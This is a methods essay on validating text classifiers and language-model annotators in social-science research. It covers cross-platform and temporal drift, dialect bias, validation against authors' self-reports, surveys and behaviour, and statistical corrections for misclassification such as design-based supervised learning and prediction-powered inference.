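Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues (2024), in *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, studied whether Ukrainian posts got more likes and shares when they expressed solidarity with Ukrainians or hostility towards Russians, before and after Russia's invasion in February 2022. The first author labelled 2,000 posts from news outlets' pages, half from before the invasion and half from after, split equally between Facebook and Twitter. The team fine-tuned two DeBERTa models on 1,600 of them. On the other 400, both models had an accuracy of about 0.87 and a macro F1 of 0.80. The team adapted the classifiers when it moved to a different kind of account.

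When the team applied these models to tweets by ordinary users in Ukraine, the models seemed to flag too much unrelated content. The team therefore trained them further on 1,000 of these tweets and counted a tweet as solidarity or hostility only if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.999. Macro F1 was then 0.75 for solidarity and 0.82 for hostility. Accuracy rose to 0.94 and 0.96, probably because ordinary users expressed solidarity and hostility less often and most tweets were easy negatives. The team published the adapted hostility model separately on Hugging Face.

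The 0.80 figure pools posts from before and after the invasion, although the study compares the two periods. The models flagged 10 percent of Facebook posts and 6 percent of tweets as hostile before the invasion, and 35 and 25 percent afterwards. If the earlier shares are about right, a random test set of 400 would contain only about 16 hostile pre-invasion posts. If a model found 12 of those 16, its true recall could plausibly be between 0.5 and 0.9.

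Kyrychenko and colleagues used a third classifier to sort posts into pro-Ukrainian and pro-Russian. It was trained on 30,000 labelled posts, all written after the invasion, so they drew no conclusions from it about the earlier months.

A newer study reports a much larger drop between sources. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, fine-tuned four encoders on 35,556 texts labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress, then tested them on Reddit comments and tweets. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random true case above a random other post, averaged over the labels. Guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out one model that had already trained on the Reddit collection, the results were:

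| | Original source | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.98–0.99 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Macro F1 | 0.86–0.88 | 0.30–0.33 | 0.28–0.32 |
| Accuracy | 0.93–0.94 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.41–0.46 |

About 81 percent of the Reddit comments were labelled normal, judging by the baseline score that Pall and Yadav publish, so a program that always answered "normal" would have been more accurate on them than any of the models.

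Several things besides the platform changed between these tests. The researchers converted the emotion labels on the Reddit comments and tweets, turning anger into "stress" and sadness into "depression". A classifier that labeled an angry comment about a referee "normal" would have been marked wrong. The original texts were also longer, averaging 118 words, compared with 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter. The excluded model had an AUC of only 0.70 on Reddit comments from a collection already used in its training, which suggests that the converted labels caused much of the drop, although later training may have overwritten what it had learned.

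The models' confidence scores were a poor guide to their accuracy. RoBERTa's accuracy on Twitter was 46 percent, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 51 percentage points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 97 percent. Rescaling the probabilities brought them closer to the models' actual accuracy but didn't improve the ranking of posts. Further training on a tenth of the new data (625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets) raised AUC by 0.22 on average. Part of that gain probably came from learning the converted labels, so a few hundred posts may help less when the codebook stays the same.

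### Change over time

Words can change meaning after a classifier is trained. In Britain, "gammon", a word for ham, became an insult for a certain kind of political opponent. *HALTT* (2026), which builds a dictionary of hateful terms over time, cites earlier studies in which hate-speech classifiers did much worse on posts written long before or after their training data. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports drops in accuracy of up to 23.4 percent on posts about COVID-19 and up to 15.6 percent on posts about elections.

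*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 models separately on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 for hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers attribute such declines to changing language and suggest that models rely too much on older meanings.

Most of GPT-4o's decline probably has a simpler cause, which is that hateful posts became rarer in the test data. One small model in the study, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post. If it labelled everything "not hateful", its F1 for that label depends only on how many posts weren't hateful:

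share not hateful = F1 / (2 − F1)

Its F1 of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022 imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 49 to 29 percent. Combining those shares with GPT-4o's F1 for each label gives its other error rates:

| GPT-4o | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that were hateful | 49% | 29% |
| F1 for hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.31 | 0.36 |
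| Precision | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Posts flagged as hateful | 55% | 49% |

GPT-4o detected the same share of the hateful posts in both years. Even with its 2017 error rates, the 2022 share of hateful posts would have lowered its F1 to 0.63. The recall of the four RoBERTa versions fine-tuned on hate speech did not decline consistently either. By the same calculation, they detected 22 to 37 percent of hateful posts in 2017 and 23 to 35 percent in 2022.

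A classifier understates a trend even when its error rates are nearly stable. The share of hateful posts fell by about 20 percentage points, but the share that GPT-4o flagged fell by only 6. F1 by year alone would not show whether the classifier was getting worse or hateful posts were becoming rarer.

A second experiment in the same study better isolates the effect of new vocabulary. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning, which shouldn't affect whether the sentence is hateful. Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10 percent of sentences. GPT-4o did so for 9 percent and the fine-tuned RoBERTa models for 4 to 6 percent. Since most researchers can't rewrite their posts this way, the practical check is to label new posts from each later period and compare the classifier's recall and false-alarm rate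 with those in the training period.

### Dialect and annotators

A classifier's scores can also differ between groups of authors. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used fine-tuned classifier, on text in African American English and Standard American English. On average, its toxicity scores were 1.8 times as high for the African American English text, and its "identity hate" scores were 8.8 times as high. Higher scores alone don't prove error, because the two sets of text may have differed in content as well as dialect.

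Earlier research traced part of the problem to the human labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Also in 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

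If coders who misread a dialect also labelled the test set, recall and precision could look equally good for both dialects. Checking this requires new labels from people who know the dialect, at least for a sample of the posts the classifier flagged.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a language model's labels with those of individual annotators from different demographic groups, and none of 21 tests found a significant difference between groups after correction for multiple testing. The largest gap was on one dataset, where the model disagreed with 38 percent of Black annotators' labels and 23 to 30 percent of other ethnic groups' labels. These tests compared groups of annotators, and a model that agrees equally well with all of them could still misread text by one group of authors.

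### Errors that follow the respondent

The most detailed evidence of differential error comes from interviews. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, analysed 2,407 open-ended interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbours in Cox's Bazar about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of these, marking each question-and-answer pair for themes such as religious aspirations, ambitions for a secular job and the family's ability to pay.

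The researchers compared prompted language models with trained classifiers on 19 of these codes. They prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 2 with a definition, four labelled examples and an explanation of each. They trained small conventional classifiers on the sociologists' codes and chose the best type for each code by cross-validation. The average F1 was 0.54 for the trained classifiers, 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.3 for both Llama models.

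To test whether errors were related to respondents' characteristics, the researchers regressed the difference between each method's labels and the sociologists' on twelve variables, including refugee status, education, income, experience of trauma and the child's sex. In F-tests at the 5 percent level, the variables jointly predicted GPT-3.5's errors in 10 of the 19 codes and the trained classifiers' errors in one. About one in 19 would be expected by chance, but the trained classifiers' one significant result, on the code for having no ambition for the child, was too strong to dismiss (p = 0.0006). Six of GPT-3.5's ten would remain significant after a strict correction for running 19 tests.

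The errors changed the study's conclusions. According to the sociologists' codes, refugees were more likely than their neighbours to express low educational ambitions, and the child's sex made no significant difference. With GPT-3.5's codes, the gap between the two groups disappeared, and parents seemed to have low ambitions for sons more often than for daughters. GPT-3.5 also found secular aspirations about three times as often as religious ones, while the sociologists found them 1.2 times as often.

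The study used interviews rather than social-media posts. The respondents spoke in Rohingya or Bengali, the models read machine translations into English, and an answer made sense only with its question. The prompted models are from 2023, and the trained classifiers were much simpler than a fine-tuned language model. The journal version (2025) lists Llama 3 among its keywords. In its abstract, Ashwin and colleagues still conclude that language models can introduce this kind of bias, but they say that training a separate model "may be preferable", having earlier written "probably preferable".

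A team with a fine-tuned classifier can run the same regression on its test set, using topic, month, platform and any known author characteristics as variables. Because the regression uses all the labelled posts, it can reveal patterns that separate scores for small subsets would not show. However, misses and false alarms can cancel out in it, as they do in totals. The team should therefore also run it separately on the true cases, where every error is a miss, and on the remaining posts, where every error is a false alarm.

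## Tests that do not rest on agreement

Tests based on agreement can't detect a mistake that the coders and the classifier share, such as treating swearing as hostility. To find one, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the coders, such as post authors' own reports, behaviour, survey answers, or posts in which the cue appears without the construct or the construct without the cue.

### Agreement through a shared cue

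Pita argues that agreement with coders shows only that a model is a reliable coder. The model may have reached the right label through words and word patterns that often occur with the construct, without checking whether the text meets the construct's definition. In moral foundations theory, for example, a text expresses care if it presents a being as suffering, treats the suffering as morally important and takes a stance towards it. A clinical report of an injury mentions suffering but takes no stance, so a model that relied on words like "harm" would mislabel it.

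Pita's evidence includes *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?* (Matz, Peters and colleagues, 2024), which used recordings of 964 four-minute speed dates between American undergraduates. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 read the transcripts and rated how likely each pair was to exchange contact details. Four people rated 500 of the transcripts, and a larger group rated the videos. Of the pairs, 23 percent exchanged details, which gave the researchers an outcome that didn't depend on any rater.

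GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.12 with the outcome, while the transcript readers' ratings had a correlation of 0.13 and the video watchers' ratings 0.31. GPT-4's ratings agreed better with people's ratings than with the outcome, at 0.21 to 0.35 depending on the question and the group of people.

Part of that difference arises because the outcome is a yes or no. A rating with a bell-shaped distribution can't correlate above about 0.72 with an outcome that happens 23 percent of the time. Dividing by 0.72 raises the figures for GPT-4 and the transcript readers to 0.17 and 0.18. If the outcome were the only thing the two sets of ratings had in common, their correlation would be the product of those figures:

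r(model, readers) = r(model, outcome) × r(readers, outcome) = 0.17 × 0.18 ≈ 0.03

The actual correlation was at least 0.21, so the ratings must have had something else in common. Matz and colleagues looked for it by correlating the use of different kinds of words with the ratings and with the outcome:

| | GPT-4's ratings | Human ratings | Actual exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
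| Negations ("not", "never") | −0.29 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Length of conversation in words | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

People and GPT-4 both treated a positive tone as a sign of attraction, though a positive tone barely predicted the outcome. Pita's own example of a shared mistake, negation, is less convincing because the human ratings hardly depended on it.

The human readers weren't simply wrong, because their ratings had an average correlation of 0.33 with what the daters reported straight after the date, compared with 0.13 to 0.23 for GPT-4. The video watchers' better results suggest that whether two people exchange details also depends on much that isn't in their words. Pita acknowledges that this is a single study, and that it tested prediction rather than coding.

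### Asking the authors

For a construct such as emotion, researchers can ask the people who wrote the posts. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 123 American social-media users, who each uploaded several of their own posts from the past year. The users marked every emotion they believed each post expressed, from a list of 27 emotions and "neutral". Of the 729 posts collected, 44 percent were text only and the rest included images.

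Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and scored it against the author's labels:

| | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
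| Annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Annotators different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Cohen's kappa between post authors and outsiders ranged from 0 to 0.45 across emotions. The majority label of the dissimilar annotators had an F1 of zero on at least half the posts. In one post, the author introduced a pet dove called Toki and marked love, excitement and optimism, though the wording makes none of these emotions obvious.

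Some of these mismatches come from the design. With 28 options, three people who read a post similarly may still choose different words, which leaves the majority label empty. Choosing "joy" where the author chose "excitement" also counts as both a miss for "excitement" and a false alarm for "joy". Nobody can check the authors' labels, and Li and colleagues kept some that looked careless. Several authors marked "neutral" on posts with clear emotional language.

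Even so, the recall figures show a risk in validating an emotion classifier only against outside coders. The models found far more of the authors' emotions than the annotators did. If the annotators' majority labels had been used as the correct answers, every emotion that the models found and the annotators missed would have counted as an error by the models.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) ran a test of this kind on speech transcripts instead of posts. They fine-tuned encoders on outside observers' ratings of podcast excerpts, then tested them on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings. They measured performance with the concordance correlation, which is like an ordinary correlation but falls if two sets of scores differ in level or spread.

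One of the encoders, ModernBERT, scored 0.64 against outside observers on valence (how positive or negative the speaker felt) and 0.31 against the speakers. The observers' ratings agreed with the speakers' at only 0.30 to 0.35, so the encoder matched the speakers about as well as the observers did. Better training on observers' labels would probably not have improved that match much. On activation (how calm or excited the speaker felt), the encoders scored near zero against the speakers.

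How researchers collect self-reports also matters. In a second dataset, actors rated their feelings after watching recordings of themselves. Their valence ratings agreed with the observers' at 0.78, and the encoders scored almost as well against the actors' ratings as against the observers'. Watching a recording puts speakers in much the same position as an observer, so their ratings may no longer capture what they felt at the time.

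Self-reports in other settings also differ from outsiders' labels. In *CAREBench* (2026), five outsiders labelled each of 500 first-person accounts of emotional events and tended to mark fewer emotions than the writers did. In the customer-service conversations studied in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), annotators sometimes labelled participants' self-reported annoyance as neutral.

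### Vaccination tweets and vaccine doses

Researchers can also compare a classifier's output with what people did, as Oh and colleagues did with vaccine doses. Their monthly correlation of 0.76 is in one respect stronger evidence than another round of coding, because the dose figures come from a source independent of the coders.

The relationship with doses also seems to reflect this label in particular. The team sampled the same number of tweets every week, so a general surge in vaccine talk couldn't have raised the counts by itself. Tweets that shared information about vaccines made up about 70 percent of the sample, and their counts didn't track doses.

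The correlation is less precise than it looks. Oh and colleagues call a correlation of 0.55 in the same monthly data non-significant, which implies no more than 13 points. With 13 independent points, the 95 percent interval around 0.76 runs from about 0.36 to 0.92. Successive months aren't independent, though, because both series rose smoothly to April 2021 and then fell. A standard approximation for the effective number of points is:

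effective n = n × (1 − a × b) / (1 + a × b)

Here *a* and *b* are the correlations between one month and the next in each series. If both were 0.7, the 13 months would carry as much information as four or five independent ones, and a correlation of 0.76 could easily arise by chance.

A correlation also ignores scale, so a classifier that missed half the relevant tweets every month would produce the same correlation as one that found them all. The tweets were in English, with no stated restriction to the United States, while the doses were American.

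The classifier found about 600 tweets a month with positive intent, enough to keep random sampling variation to around 4 percent, so that variation can't be the main reason the intent labels failed to track doses. Oh and colleagues mention limits on vaccine supply and the gap between intentions and actions as possible reasons. Timing may be another, since someone who wanted the vaccine in January might not have got it until April, and would then have stopped tweeting about wanting it. A fairer test would compare intent with doses in later months.

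The team could test its personal vaccination label more strictly with the data it already has. Weekly counts would give more than 50 points, and correlating week-to-week changes would remove most of the shared rise and fall. The team could also count tweets that contain a phrase such as "got my shot". If that count tracked doses just as well, the correlation wouldn't show that the classifier had added anything.

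### What people tell a survey

With surveys, researchers can compare the stance in a person's posts with the stance that person reports. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, linked 1,372 tweets to survey answers from the 1,129 people who wrote them. Five of the researchers coded the tweets as for or against Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks and COVID-19 vaccines, without seeing the survey answers.

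The coders did well with people who held strong views. When they marked a tweet as anti-vaccine, its author's survey answer matched more than 90 percent of the time, excluding people the survey classed as neutral. But they almost never identified neutral people, who made up 44 percent of respondents on vaccines. A classifier that reproduced these coders' labels perfectly would therefore make the public look much more divided than the survey did.

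Joseph and colleagues give several reasons besides coding mistakes why the labels on people's tweets differed from their survey answers. People's views changed between the tweet and the survey, and some answered the survey carelessly. The two sources also sometimes measured different things. For example, many parents who complained on Twitter about home-schooling during lockdowns supported the lockdowns as a health measure, but nobody could tell that from their complaints.

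Batzdorfer and Santagiustina made a similar comparison in their study of consultation submissions on artificial intelligence, where a model's scores were stable between runs but barely matched the respondents' survey answers. The correlations for each subject were:

| | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text score: safety** | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| **Text score: rights** | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
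| **Text score: explainability** | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

If the scores measured three separate concerns, the figures on the diagonal would be clearly higher than the rest. With 348 respondents, each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so the rights score matched the survey answers on explainability about as well as those on rights. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that the scores may measure a general level of expressed concern.

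The prompt probably caused part of the problem, because its only question was whether a text mentioned safety risks, and nearly everyone who mentioned them expressed some concern. The obvious next step is to ask the model how concerned the writer seems and compare again.

The mismatch also differed between groups. Relative to their survey answers, business associations expressed more concern in their public texts, by 1.00 on a standardised scale, and public authorities expressed less, by 0.70. The sample included only 38 business associations and 15 authorities, but a study that used the texts to compare the two groups' private worries would exaggerate the associations' concern relative to the authorities'.

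### Posts with the right words and the wrong meaning

Authors and survey respondents are often out of reach, but any team can build a discriminant test set of posts that share a construct's vocabulary without expressing the construct. The best-known version of this idea is in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019). They suspected that models built to judge whether one sentence follows from another only checked whether the two sentences used the same words.

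The shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words usually works. In the standard training data, 2,158 sentence pairs supported it and only 261 contradicted it. The researchers therefore generated 30,000 new pairs, half of which contradicted it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

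BERT, fine-tuned on the standard data, was 84 percent accurate on the ordinary test set. On the pairs that broke the rule, BERT and three other models were less than 10 percent accurate in most cases, though guessing would give 50 percent. Linguists who hadn't seen the new pairs before labeled 97 percent of a sample correctly, and crowdworkers labeled 76 percent correctly.

Fine-tuning on hard cases worked better than Pita's claim that it led the models to follow a narrower shortcut suggests. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on the new test. It sometimes failed on kinds of sentence left out of the extra training, and its accuracy on one of them was zero. BERT's score on the ordinary test set rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 percent, so that test set couldn't distinguish a model that relied on the original shortcut from one that had mostly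 stopped relying on it.

To apply this to posts, a team can find the most common words in the posts its classifier flags, then collect real posts that use those words but don't belong to the category. For vaccination intent, these could include tweets about a dog's rabies shot, a grandmother who wants the vaccine, or a jab the writer had last month. The set also needs posts that express intent without the usual words, such as "Booked in for Tuesday, arm at the ready".

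The team should score each kind of post separately, because BERT's accuracy ranged from 0 to 39 percent even across types of sentence that broke the same rule. The team also needs careful coders, since crowdworkers mislabelled about a quarter of McCoy and colleagues' sentence pairs.

A classifier's failure on one type of post matters more when that type is common. Suppose 5 percent of vaccine tweets mention someone else's wish to be vaccinated, and the classifier labels half of them as positive intent. Those errors would make up 2.5 percent of the vaccine tweets, more than the 2.07 percent that Oh and colleagues' classifier labelled as positive intent in total.

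### Scoring each clause of a definition

Pita proposes a method called grain calibration, which tests the parts of a definition instead of only the final label. Each part becomes a yes-or-no question simple enough for a model to answer from the words of the text. For the concept of care, the questions are whether the text refers to suffering or vulnerability, whether the welfare of a sentient being is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance towards the suffering. The model has to quote the words that justify each answer.

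A stated rule then combines the answers. For a construct that is either present or absent, Pita suggests logistic regression fitted to human labels, with each answer coded as 1 or 0:

p(care) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1 × suffering + b2 × welfare + b3 × stance)))

The researcher compares the weights with the theory. If *b1* is large and *b3* is near zero, the label depends on whether the text mentions suffering and hardly at all on the writer's stance, even if it usually matches the coders' label. The researcher would then rewrite the question about stance, or divide the definition differently, and fit the rule again.

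Oh and colleagues' definition of positive intent could be split into four questions: whether the tweet is about a COVID-19 vaccine, whether it concerns the writer's own vaccination, whether that vaccination is still to come, and whether the writer wants or expects it. All four answers would have to be yes for a tweet to count as positive intent. If the classifier then mislabelled a tweet by someone already vaccinated, the team could see which question the error came from.

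Splitting a definition into separate questions can make the model miss true cases. If it answers each of the four questions correctly 95 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will find only about 81 percent of true cases, because a single wrong "no" excludes a tweet.

Pita's paper does not demonstrate the method, leaving that to a forthcoming paper. It supports the method by citing the speed-dating study, in which GPT-4's ratings of 13 aspects of the conversation, such as humour and shared interests, together explained about twice as much of the variation in outcomes as its direct prediction did. But the direct prediction's correlation with outcomes was only 0.12, which explains about 1.4 percent of the variation, so the ratings explained only about 3 percent.

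The weights also depend on human labels, because the rule is fitted to them. If coders ignored the writer's stance, *b3* would be low even if the model answered that question perfectly. Pita suggests that such a pattern might expose a fault in the coding, but describes this as a hypothesis that needs separate evidence for the components. A weight can also be low because nearly every text in the sample has the same answer to a question. The model may choose its quotation to fit an answer it reached in some other way, so people still have to check a sample of the quotations.

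A fine-tuned encoder cannot quote the text that supports its label, but coders can still answer a question about each condition in the label's definition for a few hundred test posts. Posts that meet all but one condition are useful for a discriminant test set.

### When coders are the right standard

Many researchers would disagree that human coders need checking against something else. Anglin and colleagues treat human classifications as the established standard and agreement with them as evidence of criterion validity (a new measure's match with an accepted one). This is reasonable when trained people applying a theory's definition are the best judges available. For instance, no survey or behaviour shows whether an essay contains a sweeping negative judgement about the world.

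Outside criteria also have faults. Question wording affects survey answers, and behaviour depends on circumstances as well as attitudes. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina say that their survey is not a ground truth that proves the text scores wrong. A researcher who wants to know how strongly organisations stress AI risks in public should measure the texts, and can then treat the gap between text and survey as a finding.

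Pita also accepts that some constructs need no decomposition. Whether a sentence is positive or negative mostly depends on its words, so a model that relies on the words is measuring the right thing. For other constructs, a shortcut can be harmless as long as the cue and the construct occur together throughout the collection, but it becomes a risk when a new topic or event separates them.

Agreement is most clearly the right standard when the construct is how readers perceive a post. Li and colleagues argue against relying on outside labels for authors' emotions but accept them for toxicity and hate speech. Targets may find a post threatening even if its author says it was a joke. The choice of annotators then depends on whose perception the study is about. If it concerns how Muslim users experience anti-Muslim posts, agreement with non-Muslim coders is weak evidence, and the team needs labels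 from Muslim readers.

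## How labelling errors change a study's findings

Even when human coders are the right standard, a classifier's mistakes distort the comparisons, trends and regressions that researchers base on its labels. The classifier's F1 score is a poor guide to how large these distortions are.

### A gap that shrinks or disappears

Suppose hostile posts make up 10 percent of group A's posts and 15 percent of group B's. In both groups, a classifier finds 80 percent of the hostile posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If π is the true share of hostile posts, the classifier flags:

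share flagged = recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

The classifier labels 12.5 percent of group A's posts and 16.25 percent of group B's as positive, so a true gap of 5 points shrinks to 3.75. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, here 0.75. Statisticians call this attenuation. Labelling more posts with the classifier doesn't help, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

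Now suppose group B is more sarcastic, and the classifier misses more of its hostile posts:

| Recall in group B | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12.5% | 16.25% | 3.75 points |
| 0.60 | 12.5% | 13.25% | 0.75 points |
| 0.55 | 12.5% | 12.5% | none |
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 11.75% | −0.75 points |

At a recall of 0.60 the gap is almost zero, and below 0.55 group A appears more hostile. This error is hard to detect from the overall F1, which falls only from 0.74 to 0.67 between the first and second rows if the groups are the same size.

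### Labels that explain something else

Researchers also use a classifier's labels to explain another outcome, such as how many replies a post gets. Suppose hostile posts get 10 more replies than others, and 10 percent of posts are hostile. With a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, 64 percent of the flagged posts are hostile, and so are 2.3 percent of the unflagged ones. The measured difference in replies is therefore 10 × (0.64 − 0.023), or 6.2. If only 1 percent of posts were hostile, the measured difference would be 1.4.

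Random labelling errors can create a false effect in a regression with several explanatory variables. Many researchers believe that such errors can only shrink an effect, and so trust any effect they find, but this holds only for a regression with one explanatory variable. Suppose that half of the posts about immigration are hostile, compared with 10 percent of other posts, that topic has no effect of its own on replies, and that the classifier's error rates are the same for both topics. If the labels were correct, a researcher who compared posts with the same hostility label would find no difference between topics. But 94 percent of the immigration posts flagged as hostile really are hostile, compared with 64 percent of the other flagged posts. Because hostile posts get more replies, the flagged immigration posts get about 3 more replies than the other flagged posts. The difference among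 unflagged posts is about 1.5, so topic appears to affect replies when it doesn't.

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, took 448,000 comments from news sites that people had labelled for toxicity and relabelled them in November 2022 with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from the Alphabet company Jigsaw. Perspective had an accuracy of 92 percent and an F1 of 0.79, but it wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity.

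When the researchers predicted toxicity from likes and identity disclosure, Perspective's labels led to a false discovery of a small negative effect of likes, which they couldn't detect with the human labels. When they used the same comments to predict identity disclosure from toxicity and likes, they missed a direct relationship between likes and disclosure with Perspective's labels.

### Correcting a percentage

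If a team knows the classifier's error rates, it can solve the first formula for the true share:

π = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For group A, this gives (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 10 percent, which is correct. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) cites a correction of this general kind from a 1970 paper on medical screening.

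Correcting prevalence estimates for classifier error fails when the error rates used don't match those for the posts being studied. In the sarcasm example, recall is 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B, or 0.68 overall. A team that used the overall figure for both groups would estimate that 11.9 percent of posts in group A and 13.1 percent in group B are sarcastic, a gap of 1.2 points instead of 5. The correction needs separate error rates for each group, and therefore enough true cases in each to estimate them.

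Correcting a prevalence estimate for classifier errors is also unreliable when the construct is rare. Suppose 1 percent of posts express a construct, and the classifier has a recall of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, so it flags about 1.25 percent of posts. A random test set of 800 posts would contain about four false positives on average, but it could easily contain one or eight. Even if the team knew recall exactly, its corrected prevalence estimate would be 1.5 percent with one false positive, 0.3 percent with eight, and negative with ten.

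The formula also corrects only totals. A regression on topic, month and party would need error rates for every combination of them.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues avoid estimating error rates altogether. Their method, design-based supervised learning, relies on the researcher controlling which posts people code. It has five steps:

1. Label every post with the classifier.
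2. Draw a random sample of posts for human coding and record each post's probability of selection, *s*. The probabilities may differ, but none can be zero.
3. Split the posts into, say, five parts. For each part, use the coded posts in the other four to train a second model that predicts the human label from the classifier's label and anything else known about the post.
4. Calculate a corrected outcome for every post.
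5. Run the planned regression on the corrected outcomes, with standard errors that allow for their extra variation.

The corrected outcome in step 4 is:

corrected outcome = *g* + (*R* / *s*) × (*Y* − *g*)

Here *g* is the second model's prediction, *Y* is the human label, and *R* is 1 if people coded the post and 0 if they didn't. An uncoded post keeps its prediction. Suppose the prediction for a sarcastic post is 0.1, the coders label it hostile, and it had a one-in-ten chance of being selected for coding. Its corrected outcome is 0.1 + 10 × 0.9, or 9.1. The value is above 1 because the post also stands in for about nine similar posts that nobody coded.

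The method needs no assumption about the classifier's errors because the prediction cancels out. The team codes a given post with probability *s* and leaves it uncoded with probability 1 − *s*, so its average corrected outcome over all possible random draws is:

*s* × [*g* + (*Y* − *g*) / *s*] + (1 − *s*) × *g* = *Y*

This is true however accurate or inaccurate *g* is. The proof requires the right value of *s*. It also requires a prediction that doesn't depend on the post's own human label, which is why step 3 splits the posts.

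In the sarcasm example, suppose each group has 10,000 posts and people code a random 1,000 from each. For simplicity, the predictions here are the classifier's raw labels. In group A the coders would find about 45 false alarms and 20 misses, so the correction lowers the estimate by 2.5 points, from 12.5 to 10 percent. In group B they would find about 42 false alarms and 60 misses, so the correction raises the estimate from 13.25 to 15 percent, even if the team doesn't know that sarcasm caused the misses.

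Egami and colleagues tested the method on benchmark tasks that Ziems and colleagues had assembled, using labels from Flan-UL2, a Google model that newer ones have long since overtaken. They estimated how common each category was from 100 human labels. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| | Model's accuracy | Model labels only | Human labels only | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
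| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

For emotion, estimates from the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error, but their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 67 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent after correction. Even when labels were 90 percent accurate, the intervals in a simulated regression contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

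The 2023 method corrects for labelling errors only in the outcome variable, so it would work for a regression that predicts hostility but not for one that uses hostility to predict replies. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, the *dsl* package for R now corrects both kinds of regression.

A team that fine-tuned its classifier must also leave the training posts out when estimating the correction, or the correction will be too small. Oh and colleagues, for example, could use only their 800 test tweets. Those could correct a total for the whole period, but over 14 months they average about 57 a month, too few to correct a monthly trend.

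### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a closely related method. To estimate a share, it takes the average of the model's labels *f* over all *N* posts and subtracts the model's average error on the *n* coded ones:

estimate = mean(*f*) − mean(*f* − *Y*)

95% interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √[V(*f* − *Y*) / *n* + V(*f*) / *N*]

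Design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference give the same estimate of a share if every post has the same chance of selection for human annotation and the classifier's raw label serves as the prediction. Survey statisticians have long known the formula as the difference estimator. For regressions, prediction-powered inference corrects the equations that determine the coefficients, while design-based supervised learning corrects each post's label. Design-based supervised learning is more convenient when some posts had a higher chance of selection than others, as in an enriched sample.

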